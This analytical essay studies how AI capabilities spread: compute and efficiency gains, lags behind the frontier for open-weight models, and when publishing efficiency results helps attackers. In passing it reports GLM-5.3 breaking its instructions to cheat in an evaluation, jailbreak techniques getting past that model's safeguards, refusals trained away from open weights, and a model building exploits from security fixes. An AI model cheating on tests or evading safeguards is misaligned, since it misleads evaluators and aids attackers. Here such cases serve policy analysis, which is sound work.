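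If nobody has the capability yet, the forecast has to estimate when the leading company will reach it, then how long others will take to follow. Suppose the capability requires 100 times the effective compute of today's best model, and the leading company's training compute grows 4-fold a year while its methods improve 6-fold. The company's effective compute then grows 24-fold a year, so it reaches the capability in ln(100) / ln(24), or about 1.4 years. By then its training compute has grown about 7.5-fold. A small developer that started with a thousandth as much training compute, and gained only from cheaper hardware, has 1.5 times its original amount, so the leader now has about 5,100 times as much. If the training compute required for the capability then falls 10-fold a year and hardware keeps improving, the small developer reaches it 3.3 years after the leader. For a capability that exists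 today, the same developer would need 2.7 years.

Such a widening gap is realistic. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown 4- to 5-fold a year since 2010. Pilz and colleagues note that the largest investors have increased their spending much faster than everyone else.

### When small actors gain less

The formula assumes that a better method helps everyone by the same factor, but the ablation experiments suggest that some of the most important methods help large runs more than small ones. Forethought uses the first version of the MIT results to calculate how this affects a developer who never scales up. Along the path that training compute actually took from 2017 to 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold and doubled about every 7 months. At a constant 10^18 FLOP, it rose only 155-fold and doubled about every 13 months.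 Closing a thousandfold gap takes ten doublings, or 5.8 years at the first rate and 10.8 years at the second.

Even the slower rate may be too optimistic for the future. Almost all of the 155-fold gain came from switching from LSTMs to Transformers, which small developers have mostly done already. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, summarising the same line of research, puts the pre-training gain at 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. A thousandfold gap would take 17 years to close at 1.5-fold a year.

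The paper's appendix also gives an extreme case in which the access effect eventually stops. With A for the quality of the available methods and C for training compute, both in arbitrary units:

capability = min(A, C) × C

Suppose A is 100. A developer with 10 units of compute has a capability of 10 × 10, or 100, and one with 1,000 units has 100 × 1,000, or 100,000. If researchers then raise A to 1,000, the large developer's capability grows tenfold, but the small developer's stays at 100 because it lacks the compute to use the better methods. In this model, the small developer needs at least 316 units of compute to reach 100,000, however good the methods become, and it can get them only through cheaper chips or a bigger budget.

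Nobody has shown that real training works like this, and measured gains are smaller at small scale but not zero. If large runs became impossible or illegal, more researchers would also have reason to look for methods that suit small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

It is also unclear how far the pattern extends beyond pre-training. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers probably favours large models, because a model must sometimes succeed before there is anything to reward. Careful filtering of training data may favour small models. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped when compute was scarce but did harm when there was enough.

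These results matter most for an actor that trains from scratch, because distillation avoids much of the problem. A forecast for an actor without a teacher model should start from the 3-fold rate and include a scenario with a much lower rate.

### Ceilings, data, skill and secret methods

Some tasks have a performance ceiling, beyond which further improvement is impossible or useless. Classifiers have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a company with a thousand times more compute than a student can't do much better. A ceiling removes most of the leader's advantage by the time a small actor gains access to the capability, and it doesn't delay that access. Pilz and colleagues add that a slight advantage can still be decisive in direct competition, such as high-speed trading.

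Training a capability also requires data and engineering skill. General text is easy to collect, but a specialised capability may depend on measurements that only a few organisations own and that more compute cannot replace. If an actor lacks the data or the skill, the formula gives the earliest plausible date, and the actual date could be much later.

Access to methods is unequal too. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues expect unpublished methods to spread through leaks, independent discovery and employees who change jobs, so followers learn only some of what they know from publications. An actor that learns every new method one year late can train a given capability one year later than it otherwise would, or slightly less than a year later if its own compute is growing. An actor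 that never learns some of the methods waits much longer. At the 1.3-fold yearly gain suggested earlier for better network designs and optimizers alone, a thousandfold gap takes 26 years to close, or 13 with hardware gains.

### What the observed lags show

Open-weight models provide a rough check on these forecasts, because their release dates show how soon other developers match the leaders. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) matches each major open-weight model to the first public closed model that reached its score on an index of general capability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights in November, but it grows every day until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight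 model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Epoch AI's index gives similar figures. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months, up from the three months it reported the previous October.

The lag in cybersecurity is longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) reported that the best open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about where closed models had six to seven months earlier. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), had estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. More recent tests in AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) suggest that this gap has broadly held. The two models did about equally well on three new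 simulated networks, and Kimi's weights came out about five months after Claude Mythos 5.

These lags are consistent with the formula but are a weak test of it. If efficiency and hardware together improve 13-fold a year, a lag of 93 days means the follower had about half the leader's compute, and a lag of six and a half months means it had about a quarter. Those ratios are plausible for large companies. But if a follower had only a tenth, the formula would predict a lag of 11 months. A lag of three months would then need another explanation, such as distillation, because efficiency alone would have to improve about 10,000-fold a year. Without the companies' compute figures, outsiders can't tell which case applies.

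The dates also refer to public releases. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true lag between developers longer.

None of these followers is a small actor with a thousandth of the leader's compute. The lags show when such an actor can download a model with a given capability, which is usually long before it could train its own. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that, as of August 2025, models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips matched the best performance of a year or less before. By comparison, the formula's central estimate for training across a thousandfold compute gap is 2.7 years. A forecast of who can use a capability should therefore take the earlier of the expected release of open weights and the formula's date. The formula's date matters most if developers withhold the weights of a dangerous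 model, because small actors then have to train their own, steal one or wait.

### Why a matching score is weak evidence

A follower can match a leader's benchmark score without matching the capability that worries people, partly because developers can train for the tests they know about. *How far behind are open models?* compared scores on 17 benchmarks and found open models 4 to 6 months behind on public ones but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

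The model may also find a way around the test. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 broke its instructions to get correct answers in an evaluation by the security company Irregular. It succeeded at multistage attacks in a separate evaluation, so the cheating doesn't show that it was harmless. But cheating makes a score hard to interpret until someone has read how the model got its answers.

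A more basic problem is that most benchmarks test short tasks, whereas a serious attack is a long chain of them. AISI tested models on 70 separate cybersecurity tasks and on a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the separate tasks, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it. On the simulated attack, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model released seven months before it. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them, but a difference in this direction is expected because the chance of failure compounds with each step. Without retries, a model that completes each step 99% of the time would finish all 32 steps in 72% of attempts, and a model that completes each step 95% of the time would finish in only 19%.

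A low score can understate what a model can do. AISI did not tune its set-up for the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Those models were also much cheaper to run. One full attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. Repetition won't help, though, if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

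Safeguards can matter as much as ability. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work at Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and has an interest in this comparison. Still, anyone who holds a model's weights can train away its refusals, so a criminal may get more help from a slightly weaker open model than from a stronger closed one.

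AISI also warns against using cybersecurity scores to draw conclusions about other capabilities, and the overall index does not show whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. Forecasting a dangerous capability requires a test of that capability, preferably a private one with long tasks.

### Whether defenders can use the lead time

The lag gives leading companies some time with a capability before most potential attackers have it. Pilz and colleagues suggest that companies could use this time to prepare defences. For example, a company whose model finds software flaws could report them before someone with a weaker model can exploit them. Even near a performance ceiling, a company with far more chips can run many more copies of its model.

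In April 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and gave access only to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues say that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About four months later, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which can also build complete attacks by itself. Defenders used this lead time, but finding a flaw protects users only after someone fixes it and they install the fix.

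Attackers can also learn from security fixes. In Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, researchers at Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet shipped to users. The model worked out what each fix was for and built working attacks on six recent releases for about $1,000 each. A victim only had to load a web page, and the attacker could then read files on their computer. A stronger model doesn't help defenders much here, because they have already found the flaw and written the fix, and what remains is to get it to users faster.

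The useful lead time is therefore the lag minus the time defenders take to find flaws, write fixes and get them installed. If a capability spreads in six months and those steps take two months, one month and three months, defenders have no lead time left. A cloud service that updates its own servers can be much faster, while a hospital with old equipment may be much slower. Tucker and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the net effect on misuse depends partly on how quickly people adopt defences.

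It also depends on who the attacker is. Individuals are years behind the leaders in what they can train, but a well-funded government may be only months behind, and may not need to wait for anyone to release weights. Companies may not build defences unless they are paid to. Pilz and colleagues expect that governments may have to commission defences, and that some would need legal permission to operate inside sensitive networks.

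Biology is probably the hardest case. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. A cure also has to be tested and manufactured, which a better model can only partly speed up. In such a field, a longer lead is mainly useful for measures that don't rely on the stronger model, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and controlling laboratory equipment. If the danger is that a model escapes its developer's control, the leaders may not be able to trust their own models to defend against it, while falling compute requirements still let more actors build such a model.

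## How to judge what publication adds to the spread of an efficiency gain

Publishing a finding helps an actor only if the actor can then train a capability sooner than it otherwise would have. Judging this requires estimating when the actor would get access to the capability if the developer published the finding, and when it would if the developer didn't. The second estimate depends on how else the finding could reach the actor and how soon someone else would discover it.

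### How a gain reaches other actors

| Route | What it passes on | What the recipient still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | The method, and the knowledge that it works | Compute, data, engineers and a working program |
| Code | A working version of the method | Compute, data and some engineering |
| Open weights | One model's capabilities, without the method | Chips to run the model |
| Distillation | Some of a stronger model's capabilities, without the method | Access to the stronger model, and compute to train the student |
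| Staff changing companies | The method, plus know-how that nobody wrote down | Compute and data |
| Theft | Whatever the thief takes, such as weights, code or data | Chips, and compute for training if the thief took only the method |
| Independent rediscovery | The method | Time, researchers and compute for experiments |

The table shows the most that each route can pass on, but a typical paper passes on far less. Pan (2026), in *From RL Papers to Framework Code*, counted how often new reinforcement learning methods reached seven open-source frameworks that many developers use to train language models. Of 1,598 papers that proposed a general method between January 2025 and June 2026, 37 had their method added to at least one framework. When methods were added, it usually happened quickly, with a median of 30 days. Five frameworks added a method called GSPO within a week of its publication.

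In a sample of the 2025 papers, 44% of the methods included in public frameworks had public code, and so did 44% of those left out. The size of the experiments seemed to matter more. Of the included papers, 41% reported training a model with at least 30 billion parameters, compared with 10% of the others. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a paper from a large developer with large-scale experiments is much more likely to spread than the average paper. Pan also can't observe what companies do in private. A company with its own training code can use a method that no public framework includes.

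Keeping a method secret doesn't stop distillation if the developer sells access to the model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Secrecy also doesn't stop employees from changing jobs, which Pilz and colleagues thought had become the main way efficiency gains left the leading companies.

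### The counterfactual arithmetic

Suppose an actor has too little compute by a factor of G. Other progress cuts the requirement by a factor of r each year. A new finding would cut it by a further factor of g, and the actor would get the finding anyway after d years, by whatever route. If the developer publishes now, the actor gets access after:

years with publication = ln(G/g) / ln(r)

If g is at least as large as G, publication gives the actor access at once. Without publication, the actor gets access by the faster of two routes. Other progress alone may close the gap, which takes ln(G) / ln(r) years. Or the actor may get the finding after d years and then wait until any remaining gap closes.

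Let r be 3, g be 2 and d be 1. If the developer publishes, an actor that is fourfold short gets access after ln(2) / ln(3), or 0.63 years. Otherwise it gets access after one year, when it gets the finding and its remaining gap is less than twofold. Publication brings access forward by 0.37 years, or about four and a half months. An actor that is a thousandfold short needs 5.66 years either way, because even without publication it gets the finding more than four years before it has enough compute.

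| Shortfall in compute | Access with publication | Access without | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | At once | 0.37 years | 0.37 years |
| 2-fold | At once | 0.63 years | 0.63 years |
| 3-fold | 0.37 years | 1.00 year | 0.63 years |
| 4-fold | 0.63 years | 1.00 year | 0.37 years |
| 5-fold | 0.83 years | 1.00 year | 0.17 years |
| 6-fold | 1.00 year | 1.00 year | None |
| 1,000-fold | 5.66 years | 5.66 years | None |

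Publication stops helping once the shortfall reaches g × r^d, which is 6 in this example. It saves at most ln(g) / ln(r) years, about seven and a half months here. Faster background progress reduces this maximum time saved. If r were 10, a twofold gain would save at most 3.6 months, but it would help actors up to 20-fold short.

The weakest input is d, because nobody can observe it and it differs between actors. A rival company may make the same discovery within months, while a small group may have to wait until somebody publishes it. If the finding would otherwise stay secret for six years, even the actor that is a thousandfold short gains about four months from publication. So distant actors gain nothing from publication only if the finding would otherwise get out before they need it.

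One clue to d is how much compute the discovery took. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 published innovations behind two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or on eight H100 chips, so plenty of groups could have discovered them. But among innovations that needed significant compute, the amount has grown about 2.5-fold a year, so small groups will probably find it harder to rediscover new ones. These figures also leave out failed experiments, which papers rarely report. A group rediscovering an innovation would need compute for those too.

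### When published findings build on each other

The arithmetic assumes that nobody builds on the finding, but researchers improve each other's methods, and a finding that comes out a year earlier gives them an extra year to do so. Suppose that during that year they find a further twofold gain which they wouldn't otherwise have found, and that the lead lasts. The actor that is a thousandfold short then faces a 250-fold gap instead of a 500-fold one, and gets access after 5.03 years instead of 5.66. That is 0.63 years sooner, compared with no difference in the simple version.

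Actors closest to having enough compute may now gain less than those further away. An actor that is 1.5-fold short of the compute it needs still saves only 0.37 years, because it gets access at once and doesn't need the later work.

This depends on the lead lasting five years. If researchers would have found the same improvements by then anyway, the distant actor gains nothing from publication. The extra factor in the formula should therefore be the lead that remains when the actor has almost enough compute. That lead is very hard to estimate.

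The evidence that published findings accumulate is better than the evidence on how long such a lead lasts. Of the 17 innovations that Barnett catalogued for DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek had developed only five, and even that probably overstates its share, since companies tend to cite their own work. One of the other twelve was multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens at once. Researchers in the US and France had published it about eight months before DeepSeek released its own version. Barnett attributes 29 of all 36 catalogued innovations to industry, so companies that publish have supplied much of what their competitors build on.

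### How much progress do developers share?

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the progress that all developers share from the advantages of particular companies. They took 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and explained each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by its training compute, release period and developer. On the log-odds scale they used for scores, ten times the compute raises a score by 0.789. For the same compute and kind of developer, models from the last period scored 0.692 higher than models from the first. Using 10^(0.692/0.789), or about 7.5, times the compute would raise a score by the same amount.

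Shared progress was therefore 7.5-fold over about a year and a half, or roughly 3.5-fold a year. The differences between developers were larger. Microsoft got 61 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much.

We can't safely attribute the 7.5-fold gain to published research or the 61-fold gap to secrets. Shared progress includes any improvement among developers in general, which could have come from open weights, distillation, hiring or parallel discovery as well as from papers. Mertens and colleagues also count good datasets and teacher models as part of a company's "secret sauce", so a company may look efficient because it trained on the outputs of someone else's model. Even after they allowed for who made each model and when, efficiency differed 41-fold between models near the top and bottom of the range, which a company's secrets can't explain.

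The estimate of shared progress is also fragile. All of the 7.5-fold gain had appeared by the middle period. The same calculation gives only about 2.2-fold on the results for ten major developers, and about 50-fold on the larger half of those developers' models.

The compute needed to score 15% on the test, after correcting for guessing, fell 50-fold among the major developers and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers are included. Mertens and colleagues attribute the 50-fold fall about equally to shared progress and to company advantages. But that figure compares Google's Flan UL2 with Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model and training the result on the larger model's outputs, and the compute figure for Minitron appears to leave out the larger model's training. Someone without such a model to start from could not have repeated the 50-fold reduction,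 even after reading every paper.

At the frontier, compute explained 80–90% of performance. The best model of the first period was Llama 2 70B, and the best of the last was GPT-4.5, which used nearly 5,000 times as much compute by an unofficial estimate. This is fairly good evidence that published methods alone won't let a developer with little compute catch up with the leaders. It is much weaker evidence about whether those methods will let such a developer reach a fixed level of dangerous capability. For that question, the fall in the compute needed to reach that level matters more. The study also excludes reasoning models, whose methods have spread somewhat differently.

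### What the imitators of GPT-3 lacked

OpenAI's May 2020 paper on GPT-3 described the network's design and the main training settings, but OpenAI did not release the weights or the training code. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Cottier, 2022), a set of case studies of nine models, traced what happened next. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, after seven months. Meta's OPT-175B, the first successful attempt to replicate GPT-3 itself, came after 23 months.

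The main obstacle to replicating GPT-3 was getting enough compute, followed by finding engineers who knew how to train large models. Data and algorithmic ideas were not serious bottlenecks, partly because most of the ideas were already public. A group with about $10 million for compute would have needed perhaps four people with two years of experience between them. With $2 million, it would have needed the skill and hardware of one of the top three to seven laboratories. EleutherAI, an independent group of researchers, tried to replicate GPT-3 with donated compute and got as far as a model with 20 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion.

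Cottier also estimated how much individual disclosures helped replicators. Developers nearly always published their training settings, which probably saved a replicator about 8% of its compute (90% interval: 1% to 20%). By the arithmetic above, that equals about four weeks of background progress. If OpenAI had also released its training code, EleutherAI might have finished two months sooner and Meta two weeks sooner. These are one researcher's best guesses, but it makes sense that Meta would have gained less, because it could write its own code more easily.

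DeepMind and Google already had the chips and the engineers, but they didn't know how useful such a large language model would be. Cottier thinks publicity about GPT-3's abilities sped up imitation more than anything else did. A company can therefore speed up its rivals by showing that something works, even if it doesn't explain how.

Cottier estimates that without the papers on GPT-3 and on scaling laws, it would have taken another six months (90% interval 1 to 18 months) for anyone else to discover either a model with GPT-3's capabilities or the scaling laws behind it. This is one of the few published estimates of d. For a twofold gain and threefold yearly progress, a d of six months means publication helps only actors less than 3.5-fold short of compute. Across the interval, that limit ranges from about 2.2-fold to 10-fold.

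Better hardware explains most of the fall in training cost from GPT-3 to OPT-175B. The final training run cost about $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B, about a seventh as much. Meta used Nvidia's A100 chips, which can be up to six times as efficient as the V100 chips OpenAI had used. Crediting the whole fall to published methods would greatly overstate their effect.

### The Transformer

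Google researchers published the Transformer in June 2017, in a paper that gave the full design and training procedure. Barnett estimates that the paper's experiments took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total, on a single machine with eight chips, so almost any university laboratory could have repeated them. OpenAI built its first GPT model on the design within about a year, and both Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 still use it.

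The Transformer's efficiency gain, estimated at about 77-fold at 2017 levels of compute in small experiments, is so large that the value of publication depends almost entirely on d. An actor 50-fold short of the compute it needs gets access as soon as it has the finding, so publication saves it one year if d is 1 and three years if d is 3. I would not trust any precise value of d here.

The experiments were cheap and earlier papers had introduced attention, so another group might have found the design soon afterwards, or it might have taken years.

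The Transformer is probably the clearest case of a finding that others built on. Many later innovations in Barnett's catalogue, such as rotary position encoding and FlashAttention, improve it. If Google had kept the design secret, researchers elsewhere would have had no such design to improve, so even actors with very little compute probably gained from the paper in the long run.

Distillation can't explain the early uptake, because there was no stronger model to copy. Compute explains a lot of what followed. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, nearly 8,000 times as much as all the experiments in the Transformer paper. In 2017, someone with the paper and eight chips could have reproduced its translation results but not trained GPT-3.

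### Chinchilla

In March 2022, DeepMind published the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between model size and data, along with the fitted formula and the supporting experiments, but not the model's weights. A rule like this is easy to pass on because people can state it in a sentence and apply it without new code. Barnett estimates that the experiments behind it used about 10^23 FLOP, more than 2,600 times as much as those behind the Transformer.

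EleutherAI's case shows how much the Chinchilla rule could help a smaller group. Its 20-billion-parameter model took about 9.3 × 10^22 FLOP to train, and GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10^23, roughly 3.4 times as much. By Cottier's estimate, the rule cut the compute needed to match GPT-3 by a factor of three, which reduced EleutherAI's shortfall to about 1.1-fold. If other progress narrowed the gap threefold each year, the rule brought a GPT-3 equivalent forward by up to a year. If another laboratory would have published the same rule six months later, publication brought the model forward by less than five months.

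EleutherAI could hardly have found the rule by itself, because the experiments took more compute than the group's whole training run. The rule also made the engineering easier, since a model of about 15 billion parameters would now be enough. But the group would have needed about 1.2 trillion tokens of text, four times as many as OpenAI had used.

Large developers depended less on the paper. Barnett lists the rule among the innovations behind Llama 3, but Meta also ran its own scaling experiments for that model, using about 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP. A company with enough compute to do this could probably have corrected the older rule without DeepMind's help, though perhaps not as soon. The saving comes from dividing the same operations differently, not from distillation or better hardware.

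### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

DeepSeek published unusually full accounts of two models and released the weights of both. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) covers the network's design, training with 8-bit numbers, the hardware and the software that coordinates the chips. A month later, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) described how the company turned V3 into a reasoning model. DeepSeek started with a few thousand worked examples, then used reinforcement learning. It then fine-tuned the model on a mixture of the model's best answers and other data, and finished with more reinforcement learning. The mixture contained about 800,000 samples, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024).

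DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training compute by the usual formula. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or 2,000 chips running for 58 days.

Sanderson and colleagues compare this with the 30.84 million chip-hours that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B, which did no better. The difference is 11-fold. Llama 3.1 405B uses all of its 405 billion parameters for each token, about 11 times as many as DeepSeek's model uses, and the two companies trained on similar amounts of text, so nearly all of the saving comes from DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design. Others had published such designs years before, so the 11-fold difference doesn't measure what DeepSeek's disclosures added. DeepSeek contributed a better version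 of the design and evidence that it worked at this scale.

Other developers took up parts of V3 within months, including multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while it runs. *Hardware-Centric Analysis of DeepSeek's Multi-Head Latent Attention* (2025) cites two papers from February 2025 on adding it to other companies' models. DeepSeek first described the method in May 2024, in its report on V2, so the interest that V3 and R1 attracted may have mattered as much as the disclosure. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, has a design very similar to V3's.

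R1's method spread even faster. In March 2025, less than two months after the R1 paper, researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University published *DAPO* (2025), an open system for reinforcement learning with several improvements. According to Pan, one of these reached a public framework the next day, and all seven frameworks now include it. GSPO followed in July. By May, people had already made enough attempts to reproduce R1 to fill a survey, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes R1's pipeline as the de facto reference for this kind of training. This is good evidence that published findings lead to further ones, though adoption figures don't show how much compute each improvement saved.

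It is less clear that the field needed DeepSeek's paper to get there. OpenAI had already shown with o1 that reasoning training worked, and Moonshot published a report on a similar approach, Kimi k1.5, the same week as R1. For a company with strong researchers, d was probably short. Smaller groups gained more, because they got a simple recipe and a strong model to study and distil. The survey cites both attempts to repeat the reinforcement learning and a public set of 1.4 million distilled reasoning examples, so R1's influence came through the weights as well as the paper.

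Distillation may also explain some of DeepSeek's own efficiency. In a 2026 advisory on Chinese companies' use of distillation, the NSA, CISA and FBI say that DeepSeek used outputs from American models to train V3 and R1. They call its published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of that data. The agencies don't estimate how much of the models' performance came from distillation. Many of the American models they list, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, came out after the original V3 and R1, so they can only have contributed to later versions.

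If distillation contributed a lot, a developer that follows the published recipe without a teacher model will gain less from it than DeepSeek did. The low estimate from Mertens and colleagues, who found DeepSeek only 2.3 times as efficient as small developers, doesn't settle the matter because it is an average over the company's non-reasoning models and its margin of error includes no advantage. A better test would be to apply the published methods to training data without outputs from stronger models and measure how much compute they save.

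## How to decide whether to publish an efficiency result

The counterfactual arithmetic shows how many months publication would save an actor that wants to train a dangerous model. A developer deciding whether to publish also has to consider who else would benefit, whether it could keep the result secret, and the downsides of secrecy.

### The case against publishing

An optimizer that halves the cost of training a tutoring system may also halve the cost of training a system that writes malware. Publishing a 1.2-fold gain that several groups are close to finding often changes little, because most actors either already have enough compute or have far too little for the gain to matter. This argument is much less convincing for a discovery as large as the Transformer.

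A developer can't take back a method once it is published, so it has reason to wait a year if it expects to learn something important in that time, such as whether its next model can help someone make a pathogen. But outsiders can't get that year back either, and they could have used it to check the result or prepare for its effects.

Faster progress also leaves less time to prepare for advanced AI. In the 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom argued that extra openness would speed up work on capabilities more than work on safety, because safety researchers would probably publish most of their work anyway. He expected only a modest effect on the overall pace and worried more about a closer race. If every developer has the same algorithms, only compute and data set them apart, so more of them end up near the front. In a close race, a leader that needs six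 months to build and test a way of controlling an otherwise working system can't take that time without risking its lead. It also can't accept a safety measure that makes the system a hundred times slower. A larger group of competitors is also more likely to include one that goes ahead without adequate safeguards.

Bostrom thought these concerns might not apply to early research. If advanced AI is far off, a method invented today will have spread by the time it matters, whether or not its inventor publishes it. This defence of openness was reasonable in 2017, but it is weaker now that companies have built models they consider too dangerous for general release.

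### The case for publishing

Outside researchers can make AI safer if developers let them see how their systems work. Bostrom suggests that people fool themselves more easily about the safety of a system they are building than about its abilities, because abilities are easier to test. Outsiders could correct that bias, but they could also use the same details to build more capable systems. A company can tell regulators and the public much of what they need to know, including what its system can do and what it plans to do next, without explaining its training method.

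Outsiders need the method to check an efficiency claim. Wen and colleagues showed that many optimizers' advertised gains shrink under careful tuning, which they could test only because the inventors had published the optimizers. If a company keeps its method secret, outsiders can only trust or ignore the figure it reports.

Secrecy can also concentrate power in whichever company has the best methods. Bostrom says that openness makes a monopoly less likely, but that sharing algorithms makes compute more important, so influence over AI would follow existing wealth and political power more closely. How widely a published method spreads power depends on the scale at which it works. A method that helps only with training runs above 10^25 FLOP mainly benefits a few large rivals, while one that works on a few hundred chips benefits far more people but spreads dangerous capabilities just as widely.

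Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, want researchers to ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" They reject the argument, often made by developers, that withholding a result is pointless because somebody else will soon publish it. If every laboratory publishes because it expects the others to, the result spreads quickly even if all of them would have preferred a delay. But a developer that withholds a result alone doesn't get the benefits of a rule that everyone follows. It should therefore estimate how long withholding would delay the result's spread twice, once with the behaviour it expects from its rivals and once assuming they follow the same rule. The second estimate deserves more weight when a company is large enough for others to copy its practices.

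Science also depends on publication. DeepSeek-V3, for example, borrowed many innovations from earlier work. Bostrom expects the near-term effects of openness to be mostly good, since better AI is useful in fields such as healthcare and transport. But openness also helps dangerous capabilities spread, so the argument for publishing is strongest for results that don't put such a capability within anyone's reach.

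### When disclosure helps attackers more than defenders

A published result helps attackers if they can use it and wouldn't soon have obtained it anyway. It helps defenders under the same conditions, provided they also have a defence that works and a way to get it to the people at risk. Shevlane and Dafoe use these conditions to explain why researchers who find software flaws usually disclose them. A software company can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and computers can install it automatically.

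In other fields, publication helps defenders less. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. There was no cheap fix, because owners would have had to give up master keys altogether and change the locks by hand. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, since the blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone protect against a nuclear attack.

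Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their main reason is that misuse of AI often exploits social habits that are hard to change. For example, criminals have used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and people can't easily stop recognising each other by voice. Automatic detection is only a limited defence. When the developers of Grover, a model that writes fake news, used a detector to filter out text it recognised as machine-written, the remaining text was harder to detect.

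This argument is from 2020 and is mostly about fake text and voices. Many of today's worries are about attacks on software, where fixes do work. However, an efficiency result is more like the centrifuge blueprint than a report of a software flaw, because defenders don't learn what to fix from a better optimizer. They may be able to use it to train better models, and governments can learn from the result that their estimates of compute requirements are out of date. But governments need to know only the size of the gain to learn this.

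Publication most helps actors who are capable enough to use a result but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". This zone differs for each part of a publication. A new idea is most useful to strong laboratories that narrowly missed it, code to weaker groups that couldn't have written it, and weights to people who can't afford to train a model. Shevlane and Dafoe also advise judging a whole line of research instead of a single paper. For example, critics who thought the worries about GPT-2 were misplaced said its text was too hard to steer for automated propaganda, but later models soon began to fix that weakness.

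The framework covers only security, and mainly deliberate misuse. Even when disclosure helps attackers more than defenders, the wider benefits of sharing the research could outweigh the harm.

### Who gets delayed when a developer withholds a model

Withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get an equally good one. Commey (2026) formalises this point mathematically in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, may steal weights, distil a hosted model or use a foreign one. Defenders with small budgets often can't, so withholding a model can delay them more than it delays the adversaries.

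In the model, each group finds an adequate substitute at a random time. The rate is λ_S a year for sophisticated adversaries and λ_D for defenders, so the average waits are 1/λ_S and 1/λ_D years. The probability that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). If the model's usefulness to the group is q, then:

expected capability added by immediate release, after t years = q × e^(−λt)

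Commey's illustrative rates for getting a substitute are 0.95 per year for adversaries (λ_S) and 0.70 for defenders (λ_D), which give average waits of 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year of restriction, the chance of still having no substitute is 39% for adversaries and 50% for defenders. If the model is equally useful to both, immediate release therefore adds more to defenders' expected capability than to adversaries'. In general, restriction gives adversaries an advantage in access exactly when λ_S is greater than λ_D.

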